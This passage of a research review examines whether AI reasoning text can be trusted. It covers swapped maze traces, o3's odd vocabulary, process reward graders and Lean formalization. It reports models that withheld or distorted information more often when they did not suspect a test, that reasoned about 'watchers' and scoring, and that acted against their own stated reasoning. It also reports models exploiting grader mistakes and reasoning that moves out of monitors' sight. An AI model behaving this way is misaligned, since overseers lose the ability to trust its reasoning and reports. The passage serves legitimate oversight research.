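| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and far better on caves, which have open chambers and looping corridors. But none of the traces written by the models trained on swapped traces was valid. These models typically wrote out a search of a different maze, with a different starting cell, and then gave the right path through the maze in the question. When the researchers repeated the random-wall experiment with different initial weights, the model trained on swapped traces again did better on every kind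 of maze.

Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces were less accurate than models trained only on swapped ones. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With every trace swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded that of a model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that models benefit from consistent traces, whether or not the traces are correct.

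The dip may occur because a model can learn to rely on traces that are always relevant, or to ignore traces that never are, but neither habit is reliable when the two kinds are mixed. If so, the steps may affect the path given by a model trained only on relevant traces but not the path given by one trained only on irrelevant traces, even though their paths look equally good. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers did not alter a finished trace to see whether the path changed.

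### What the irrelevant steps contributed

The swapped models' original training did not encourage them to develop a private code in which "create 1 4" stood for some useful fact about the maze in the question. The researchers paired traces with mazes at random, so a trace carried no information about the maze beside it. The model had to work out the path from the description of the maze, which it could still read. The steps were therefore closer to decoration than to a strict shortcut, at least before GRPO, which could in principle have rewarded some useful code.

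Still, the traces helped somehow, since the model trained on answers alone solved only 10.0% of Wilson mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may act as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(correct answer | T, A) > P(correct answer | T)

This inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. The swapped traces may also have helped earlier, during training, because they still showed which cells are next to each other and how distances add up, which a network that starts with random weights has to learn.

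Another experiment in the same paper makes the second explanation more plausible. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Wilson mazes solved | Other loop-free mazes solved | Caves solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
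| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, which seems to overstate the agreement. A pretrained model can give correct answers after irrelevant steps, but here the irrelevant steps were no better than none, and on caves they were much worse. Correct steps raised accuracy by 21 points on the unfamiliar loop-free mazes. The researchers point out that Qwen may have seen maze problems before, which would help explain why answers alone were enough.

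Caves are the exception. The model trained on correct traces did worse there than the one trained on answers alone, and only about a third of its correct answers followed a valid trace. So even a pretrained model that writes its steps in English can give the right answer after the wrong steps when the problems are unfamiliar.

The small models are a poor guide to what English words mean in large ones. Their training data used "create" and "close" only in maze traces, whereas a language model's training data uses most words in many other ways. The small models were also surprisingly brittle. The Wilson model solved only 5 of 100 grids where the start and goal were in open space. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that larger models' reasoning text need not have a meaning people can interpret, though it might.

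Some of the same researchers go further in a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), arguing that treating the text as thought creates false confidence in the answers. They exempt commands that a model sends to other software, because these must have a meaning outside the model. For example, the computer's response to a command to delete a file establishes what the command does, but nothing comparable establishes the meaning of a word that only the model will read.

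### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

A large pretrained model can also come to use words in unusual ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, examined the reasoning text of OpenAI's model o3. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure…*, words such as "marinade", "vantage", "overshadow" and "illusions" appeared there far more often than in ordinary web text.

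Some of o3's words had fairly stable uses. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" seemed to go with breaking rules. An overseer could learn such words from examples, just as they could learn from a few labeled images that the driving model had swapped two names. "Illusions" and "overshadow" turned up in phrases like "disclaim illusions", and their meaning shifted from one passage to the next, so no fixed definition would work for them. A word without a stable use isn't a misgrounded concept, because a misgrounded concept responds systematically to something.

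In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya study versions of o3 saved during training, before OpenAI had done any safety training. They examine how often the model reasoned about who might be checking or scoring its work, beyond what the task itself described. As reinforcement learning went on, the model used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and those words referred to such outside checks more often. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this because the words look innocuous. They distinguish them from "disclaim" and "illusions", which they associate with degenerate reasoning.

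A summary of an interview with Schoen, The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, reports that the unusual vocabulary grew sharply during training but that its meanings kept varying with context. The vocabulary was therefore not becoming a fixed code. It grew even faster on an ordinary science benchmark than on tests of alignment.

The best candidate for a word used without its usual meaning is "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Testers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but named the wrong tester, such as Redwood. The natural reading is that the model was mistaken about who was testing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest another possibility, that "Redwood" had become a word for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In five of their test environments, the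 model they studied used it more often than "OpenAI".

These two readings call for different responses from an overseer. If the word has its ordinary meaning, the model has a false belief about who is running the test. If it means "some safety test", the belief is true and the word is misgrounded. A reader can't tell which reading is right from one transcript, but can compare many transcripts to find out what the word correlates with.

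Even when o3 used ordinary words here, its concepts seem not to have matched human ones. It would use "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably within a few sentences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tried to change its behavior by shifting its internal state along a direction meant to separate evaluation from real use. In some tests, shifting it either way removed the bad behavior. They conclude that "evaluation versus deployment" isn't the right concept for this model. The model may instead have been tracking something like "whatever decides the score", for which English has no common word.

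Some of this text affected what the model did. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which announced the joint study with Apollo, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning and let the model continue. The model withheld or distorted relevant information more often when they removed passages about being tested, and less often when they added such passages. The added passages apparently had roughly their ordinary meaning for the model, since they made it behave as one would expect of somebody who suspects a test. The experiment doesn't show whether "illusions" or "marinade" also had an effect.

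The joint study also found the opposite pattern, in which the model reasoned its way to the appropriate action and then took a different one. So the same model's reasoning text may affect its actions in some cases but not in others.

O3 is also an old model, and its reasoning text is unusual. The reasoning text of most other developers' models reads much more like ordinary English. Researchers disagree about whether this is because those developers trained the text to be readable. If it is, o3 is the better guide to what reasoning text looks like without that training.

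### Left-out hints and wrong explanations

Most research on whether reasoning text can be trusted does not test whether its words carry their usual meaning. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), described in Amii's *Unreliable narrators*, Chen and colleagues put small hints into prompts. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* illustrates this kind of test with a prompt that mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). If the model switches its answer to (A), the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

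*AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* reports as its main result that the models were unfaithful most of the time, and in many cases almost all the time. They were unfaithful in the sense that they didn't mention the hints they had used. A model can leave out a hint and still use every word in its ordinary sense, and a model that used "larger" to mean "closer" could pass the test by mentioning every hint.

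*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test even as a test of faithfulness. The paper objects that the test treats a failure to mention a hint as proof of unfaithfulness, although a network's internal computation may not fit neatly into a step-by-step account.

A small experiment on compilers is closer to the driving model, because its measure of success does not depend on the explanation. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a programmer can add directives to change the result, for example to make the program process several items of data at once. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 try to speed up ten standard benchmark programs. In each of ten rounds, Claude saw a few measurements from the processor, wrote a hypothesis about what was slowing the program down, chose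 one of twelve changes and received the results.

The model's changes made the program faster 72% of the time, but the measurements changed as its explanation predicted only 41% of the time. If both figures cover the same decisions, the program got faster in at least 31% of cases even though the explanation's prediction was wrong. In one example, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%.

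An overseer who judged the model by its results would have trusted many explanations that were wrong. But the model was still using "cache misses" in the usual sense. Its claim was false, probably because the measurements reveal little about what happens inside a processor. In a second task, tuning the training of a small neural network, the model had direct access to the relevant quantities, and its explanations proved correct 90% of the time, although its changes helped only 60% of the time.

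The figures are shaky. Chacón Sartori, the study's only author, used just ten programs in the compiler task and estimates that the explanation scores are uncertain by 10 to 15 points. An appendix on how much history the model should see reports an average success rate of at most 33.3% for the model's changes, without explaining why this is so far below 72%. Chacón Sartori argues that the model's actions weren't based on its explanations, but didn't test this by altering an explanation.

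### Tasks that need written steps

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the Anthropic study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argued against drawing broad conclusions from it, because a model in the hint test needs hardly any hidden reasoning to copy an answer from the prompt. But a plan to deceive an overseer may involve so many dependent steps that the model has to write some of them down.

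Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. To solve a longer problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. If the model can't solve the problem any other way, the text must contain information that the answer depends on.

METR tested whether an overseer can read that information. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and some of the clues were too complicated to use without written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), when a model used one of these clues, its text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this.

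This result is the strongest reply to the maze experiments. The monitor read the text without any special knowledge of how the model used words, so a model writing in a private code should have escaped detection. However, the result only concerns whether the model was using a clue, which is a fairly coarse fact. A monitor could detect this and still misinterpret a particular word. For instance, it could have detected that GPT-5 was reasoning about a safety test without determining whether "Redwood" meant the organization.

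Valmeekam and colleagues recommend checking the solutions separately instead of reading the text. That works for mazes, where a short program can verify a path. It is much less helpful when people want to read the reasoning because they can't judge the answer. Reading the reasoning also seems to be useful in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning of models such as GPT-5 Thinking can be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and outputs.

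The number of tasks that need written steps is probably shrinking. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their reasoning text contains. Models that predicted text more accurately after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing, and some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning text.

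Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily an overseer can monitor a model, because a model that could solve a problem silently might still write out its reasoning honestly. Even so, they expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as capabilities grow. Safety researchers had already raised this concern about OpenAI's Astra model, which appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, September 2026).

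### When a private meaning is a shortcut

Unlike the driving model's concepts, reasoning text may have no effect on the answer. It contains a strict shortcut only if the correct answer depends on the text and if some word in it systematically means something other than what it appears to mean.

Editing a model's reasoning can test whether a word is misgrounded and whether it is causally important. Suppose somebody suspects that the model uses "Redwood" to mean "some safety test". If the word is causally important, deleting it should change what the model does next, at least some of the time. If the suspicion is right, replacing it with "some safety test" should leave the behavior unchanged, while replacing it with "the organization Redwood Research" should change it. If all three predictions held across many tasks, the word would meet both conditions. If the model's answers were also correct,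 the case would closely match the driving model's "red light".

None of the cases so far meets the full standard. The swapped maze traces have the wrong content, but there is no evidence that the paths depend on that content. The edits to o3's reasoning show that text can affect behavior, but the edited passages seem to have had fairly ordinary meanings. The weakness of the check does carry over from the small models, since a reward for correct answers alone can't penalize a private meaning that leads to them. It is less certain whether training produces such meanings, and for most words pretraining strongly favors their usual meanings.

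METR's finding is therefore good news with a qualification. The tasks where overseers learn most from the text are also those where a misgrounded word could do the most damage, because the model relies on what it wrote. If models learn to do these tasks without writing out their reasoning, strict shortcuts in the text will become rarer, but only because the reasoning will have moved to internal states that have no names.

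Developers could also train models to depend on their text more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without labels or a monitor. The method made the text easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it. In other models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

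The measure of informativeness behind this method is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By itself, it can't distinguish ordinary meanings from private ones. If T is the reasoning text, Y the output and f any consistent renaming of words that can be undone, then

I(f(T); Y) = I(T; Y)

A text that always swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" is as informative as one that uses them correctly. The monitors did improve, so the models presumably used most words in their ordinary senses. But the objective doesn't require this, so it could strengthen the link between text and answer while the words keep whatever meanings they acquired in pretraining. Penalizing a wrong meaning directly requires someone to check the claims in the individual steps.

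## Grading each step of a mathematical solution

Process supervision checks the individual steps of a solution. It resembles the most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts, labeling the concepts as well as the answers. Marconato and colleagues write that shortcuts are hard to detect or prevent without concept labels. But a concept label shows whether a concept matches the input, such as a dashcam image, whereas a step grader usually reads text and judges whether each step follows from the ones before it.

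### What concept labels do

Suppose annotators label a set of concepts, I, in a set of cases, S. According to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, the number of maps that fit the labels is

Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ α_i(g) = g_i for every g in S and every i in I }

Here α_i(g) is the network's output for concept i when the true concepts are g. The labels determine this output only in the cases they cover. To reach the best training score, a map α must also give the right answers.

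In the driving model, 27 maps give the right action in every scene. If annotators also label "pedestrian" in every kind of scene, the network must predict that label correctly. On an empty road or at a red light with no pedestrian, only one prediction about the light then gives the right action. When there is a pedestrian, the car stops whatever the network predicts about the light. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps, the same four that the ambulance rule left. If annotators label the light too, only the intended map remains.

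| Labels in addition to the actions | Maps left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| "Pedestrian" in every scene | 4 |
| "Red light" in every scene | 4 |
| Both concepts, but only in scenes with a pedestrian | 3 |
| Both concepts in every scene | 1 |

Labeling only "red light" also leaves 4 maps, but they are more dangerous. Two of them turn a pedestrian at a red light into a red light alone, so an ambulance using these concepts would drive on in an emergency despite the pedestrian. A designer who can label only one concept should therefore choose the one that later uses of the system depend on.

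Incomplete labels may not help much. In the experiment on adding 16 pairs of digits, concept labels alone left the concept score at 0.1 out of 100 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks, but raised it to 21.5 for the Semantic Loss.

### Two early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision for language models. It used grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version was given a few worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another was trained to imitate complete human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision because it covers every step.

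Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a grader, a second model that estimates whether a solution is right. For each model, people then checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers.

| Training | How a solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
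| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers only | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The models trained on answers alone got nearly as many answers right, but more of their correct answers came from solutions with a faulty step. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The 11.4% figure would likewise be 4.8% or 18.0%.

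In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on answers correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12. This is a single garbled sentence rather than a misgrounded concept, which would have to be systematic, but a reward for the answer can't penalize either when the answer is correct.

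The grader trained on answers was trained to predict whether a solution would end correctly, but its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a good step more easily than it can work out the answer. The grader came close to the intended concept, a correct step, although its labels didn't require it to. This is some evidence that learners can favor the intended meaning over other meanings. The researchers caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

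In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with graders based on GPT-4 and harder problems from mathematics competitions. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The grader estimates the probability p_t that each step t is correct, and the score of a solution is the product p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T. With five steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2, the score is about 0.15, so a single doubtful step can give a solution a low score. The step grader solved 78.2% of 500 test problems by choosing the highest-scoring solution from many attempts. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained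 on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues described this as a negative alignment tax, meaning the method they considered safer also performed better. But they used the grader only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training on the grader's scores could have led the model to exploit the grader's mistakes.

PRM800K also contains relatively few solutions that could involve a reasoning shortcut. A shortcut can only occur in a solution that reaches the right answer, and only 14.2% of the labeled solutions did. The researchers mostly showed labelers convincing solutions with wrong answers, to make the best use of the labelers' time.

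### Step graders in 2025 and 2026

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers now generate them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method in which a model writes several continuations from each step of a solution. The step's score is

(continuations that reach the correct answer) / (all continuations)

This brings back outcome supervision. A step that misuses a word but reliably leads to the right answer gets the highest possible score. These labels may help a grader find ordinary mistakes, but they can't distinguish a reasoning shortcut from sound reasoning.

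The main test for step graders is ProcessBench, which asks a grader to find the first wrong step in a solution or to report that there is none. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, the solutions come from various language models and four sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. If a is the grader's accuracy on solutions that contain an error and b its accuracy on solutions that don't, its score is

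F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that approves everything has an a of 0 and so scores 0, no matter how many of the solutions are correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also describes PRMBench, which compares graders' scores with expert annotations and draws on the problems in PRM800K.

Finding the first error is still difficult, according to *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026). *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that step graders usually fail on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize a solution. In a comparison from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best grader had additional large-scale step labels, and a grader trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly.

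Some graders may not be checking the reasoning at all. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) suggests that they may mainly detect whether a text reads like good reasoning. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the problem from a grader's input had little effect on its scores. In one test, a model without a grader averaged 64.4% on four sets of problems. The average rose to 66.5% when a small grader that scored each step was used to choose the best of 16 solutions. With the problem removed from the grader's input, the average was still 66.1%.

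A solution often repeats enough of the problem for a reader to reconstruct it, which may explain part of this result. The graders also used the problem when they had it, since their scores changed considerably when the researchers altered its numbers. Xu and colleagues conclude that graders mainly assess whether a text is coherent. They tested graders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

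Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, say that the cost of human labels and poor performance on new kinds of error have held step graders back. They propose training a second model to generate errors that the grader misses, while the grader learns to catch them. This improved accuracy by 3.4 points over the best existing grader. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a model trained to score well with a grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes without reasoning any better, so it is risky to use a grader as the main source of reward. A program that compares the final answer with a known solution is cheaper and much harder to fool, but it doesn't check the steps.

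### Checking inference and checking meaning

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. A grader can judge from the text alone whether a conclusion follows, but may need information from outside the text to judge whether it is true.

Sometimes a written solution contains everything a grader needs to check it. In one problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The usual solution is to call the numerator x, write x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and solve to get x = 14.

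A model might always write "denominator" for the top number of a fraction and "numerator" for the bottom one. Its solution would call the denominator x and the numerator 3x − 7, write the same equation and get the same answer, 14. The answer is right and the algebra is valid, but the model has swapped two concepts, just as the driving model can swap pedestrians and red lights.

A careful step grader can catch this error by comparing the solution's wording with the problem's, which serves as a concept label here. In the problem, the denominator is 3 times the numerator minus 7, and the solution states the reverse. This comparison doesn't require knowing which number goes on top. Existing graders may still miss the error, because every number in the solution matches the problem and the text is otherwise coherent.

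Grading is different when a step describes an image. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an earlier grader, VisualPRM, rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that wasn't in the picture. VisualPRM was given the image, and a grader given only the text would be even less likely to detect the error. Checking the final answer might not expose it either, because a false premise doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

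Suppose a drawing shows a cone on top of a cylinder. Both have a radius of 3 cm, the cylinder is 8 cm high and the cone is 4 cm high. The volume in cubic centimeters is

π · 3² · 8 + ⅓ · π · 3² · 4 = 72π + 12π = 84π

A model that describes the cylinder as on top of the cone gets the same volume, because the order of the parts doesn't affect their sum. Every step after the false description follows from it, so even a grader with perfect logic, such as a program that checks formal proofs, would find no fault in the reasoning. The error would matter if the next question were whether the object can stand on a table.

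Wang and colleagues found that misread images were the main cause of wrong steps in VisualProcessBench, a benchmark that tests graders on problems with images. Their own grader scored 67.5 out of 100 at telling right steps from wrong ones. When it was given neither the image nor any facts extracted from it, it scored 48.2, about the same as guessing. Part of this drop may have occurred because the grader was trained to work with images and text-only input was unfamiliar.

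Their method tries to check the premises separately from the reasoning. The model that solves the problem has to list the visual fact behind each step, such as "the radius is 3 cm". Another model extracts its own list of facts from the image, and a matching rule gives each of the M claims a support score, p_j, between 0 and 1. The overall reliability, r, and the factor that multiplies the grader's score for each visual step, w, are

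r = exp( (1/M) Σ_j log(p_j + 0.000001) )

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

Suppose a solution makes two claims with support scores of 0.95 and 0.92, and a third about a hole with a radius of 1 cm that the second model didn't find. The third claim gets a support score of 0, so r falls to about 0.01 and w to about 0.007. A step that the grader scored at 0.9 now gets less than 0.01.

This check works well for invented objects, but it would miss the upside-down cone. When a claim describes how a figure is put together, the matching rule compares only the names of the parts. "A cone on a cylinder" and "a cylinder on a cone" have the same parts, so the false claim gets as much support as the true one. Like the driving rule, the check is symmetric in that it treats two different arrangements alike. A more detailed matching rule could fix this particular case.

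Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the solving model can also avoid the check by claiming that a step doesn't depend on the image. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests more directly whether graders use the images. It pairs 1,000 true descriptions of pictures with 1,000 false ones, which GPT-4.1 produced by inserting one small, plausible error into each true description. A grader that judges only whether a description is well written should do no better than chance.

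A model may also report the output of a tool. If it writes that its program passed all the tests and then draws sensible conclusions from this, a grader that reads only the model's account will approve, whether or not the tests actually passed. Developers can usually fix this easily by giving the grader the tool's actual output.

Grading steps is harder when the text reports what happened in the world. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step grading to biological laboratory protocols. A grader may notice that a protocol uses a sample before preparing it, but if somebody has mislabeled a tube, the written steps are still consistent, and finding the error requires measuring the tube's contents. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether the success of process supervision in mathematics will carry over to fields such as medicine, law and biology, where errors are less clear-cut. The need for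 evidence from outside the text is another reason to doubt that it will carry over easily.

### Correct concepts with the wrong rule

When a model also has to learn its rules, labeling the concepts doesn't guarantee that it learns the correct rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* tested this on the odd-or-even sums, again training without pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. Some models also received labels for the digits, some received examples pairing the true digits with the right answer to teach the rule, and some received both. The scores below are F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for the predicted answers.

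| Help in addition to the answers | Familiar kinds of pair | Omitted kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digit labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with every digit labeled, the model failed on most of the omitted pairs, probably because many wrong rules fit the training data. For example, the rule "the sum is odd if the first digit is odd and the second is even" is right for every training pair and wrong for every omitted one. A separate score for the quality of the learned rule fell from 0.88 on familiar pairs to 0.31 on omitted ones.

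Teaching the rule alone didn't help with the omitted pairs either, because the model could still misread the digits. This roughly parallels a step grader that checks inference but not meaning. The model did well on new pairs only when it had help with both the rule and the digits. Even then, the learned rule scored just 0.69 on the omitted pairs, with large differences between runs.

A step grader has one advantage over concept labels because it can reject a bad inference when the model writes one down. But a model that has learned the wrong rule may write only valid-looking steps on familiar problems. The grader's approval of those steps is then weak evidence about how the model will reason on unfamiliar ones.

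### Weak graders and shared mistakes

Uesato and colleagues point out that process supervision requires someone who understands the task. A computer can measure how much power a chip design uses, but judging each design decision takes an expert. In the formula for concept labels, S can include only the cases that the grader can judge. If annotators can't see the traffic light when a pedestrian stands in front of it, their labels leave 4 maps instead of 1, however many frames they inspect.

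A grader also has to score steps it doesn't understand. If it rejects them, it discourages good ideas that are beyond it. If it accepts them, they go unchecked, and if it scores them by how convincing they sound, training will reward convincing writing. The early experiments offer limited guidance on this problem. In their smaller tests, Lightman and colleagues had a large grader label the work of much smaller models, whereas people overseeing a very capable system would be grading a system more capable than they are.

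A grader with a misgrounded concept can be worse than no grader. Suppose it labels every pedestrian as a red light, and let h_i(g) be its label for concept i. Training now requires

α_i(g) = h_i(g)

for every labeled case. If the grader labels both concepts in every scene, exactly one map fits, as with perfect labels, but this map is a shortcut. It gives the right action in ordinary driving, so the action labels never conflict with the grader's labels. Without the grader, the intended map was at least one of the 27 with the best possible score. With it, a network that learned the intended concepts would be penalized for every pedestrian it reported.

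Similarly, in the full driving task in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, many frames showed that the car could turn left, but the annotations marked the concepts needed for that decision as absent. Every version of the model learned to report them as absent. People made the annotations, so the problem isn't limited to automated graders.

Misgrounded concepts, which mean the wrong thing, are especially relevant when a model supplies the labels for its own grader or for a closely related model's. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a grader on a language model's own judgments, without human labels, and describes this as distilling the model's ability to evaluate. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) scores each step by how confidently a teacher model chooses which of its many specialized subnetworks to use, then trains a grader to predict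 these scores. Methods like these can pass on a model's ability to recognize careless mistakes, such as a slip in arithmetic. But a model with a misgrounded concept may apply it consistently and with complete confidence.

Using a different model as the grader helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the solver's. How often language models share misgrounded concepts is unknown, but their errors are not independent. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same variants of a question.

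The faulty driving grader mislabels every frame that shows a lone pedestrian, so a few independent labels from someone who looks at the road would expose it. There is no equally simple way to audit the grading of a mathematical step that no person can judge.

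## Machine-checked proofs of statements that were not intended

A proof assistant can check a mathematical step that no person is able to judge. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every inference in a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and Lean's axioms, regardless of the proof's length or author, so no person or trained model needs to grade the inferences.

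This guarantee covers only the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the informal problem. Somebody has to translate the problem into Lean, and the translation may be wrong.

Lean's definitions sometimes differ from the usual ones. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and Lean accepts a proof that (2 − 3) + 3 = 3. The proof is correct, but anyone who reads the minus sign as ordinary subtraction will misunderstand what it proves. The kernel also doesn't check what names mean in English. If somebody swapped the words "prime" and "composite" throughout a library, every proof would still pass, just as the driving model still stops correctly when it swaps pedestrians and red lights.

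### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to prove a Lean statement of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The statement came from a public collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026).

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of given bases, with each power used at most once. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, the sum can include powers of 3 (such as 9 and 27), powers of 4 and powers of 7. Erdős posed two versions, which differ mainly in whether the power d⁰ = 1 of a base d is allowed.

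| | Question in a 1996 paper | Statement that Aristotle proved |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Whole numbers of at least 3, with no factor common to all of them | Whole numbers of at least 3 |
| Condition on the bases | The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 | The same |
| Powers available | d, d², d³ and so on, or only those from some higher power upwards | 1, d, d², d³ and so on |
| Claim | Every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of these powers | The same |

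The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet the condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

When 1 is available, the problem has a short solution. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let x be the next one to add. For each base d, the first power not yet on the list is at least x. The powers of d already on the list therefore add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), and the total for all bases is at least

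Σ_d (x − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ x − 1

So x is never more than one above the sum of the powers before it. If those powers can make every number up to their sum, adding x extends this range without leaving a gap. Every positive whole number is therefore a sum of these powers.

Without the 1s, the argument fails. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the guaranteed total falls from x − 1 to x − 4, which allows gaps, and 5, 6 and 8 cannot be made. A proof would have to show that the gaps eventually stop. It would also have to exclude bases with a common factor, because without 1, powers of 3, 6 and 9, for instance, add up only to multiples of 3.

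Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed in the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that the proof was correct, but compared the problem to those in mathematical competitions. According to Bloom, Erdős and three colleagues posed the harder question in a 1996 paper, while Erdős alone posed the easier one in two problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in the collections too and miswritten it. Alexeev agreed that the question in the 1996 paper was still open.

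The Lean statement closely followed a question that Erdős had published, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues are only partly right to call it a misformalization, a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one. The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Any more serious mistake was probably in Erdős's own English wording. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the collection's page on the problem, now lists the two versions separately. They differ in k, the lowest power allowed, which is 0 in the solved version.

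### A missing upper bound

Problem 728 is a clearer example because its original wording made it trivial. It asked whether, for any positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, and a + b > n + C log n

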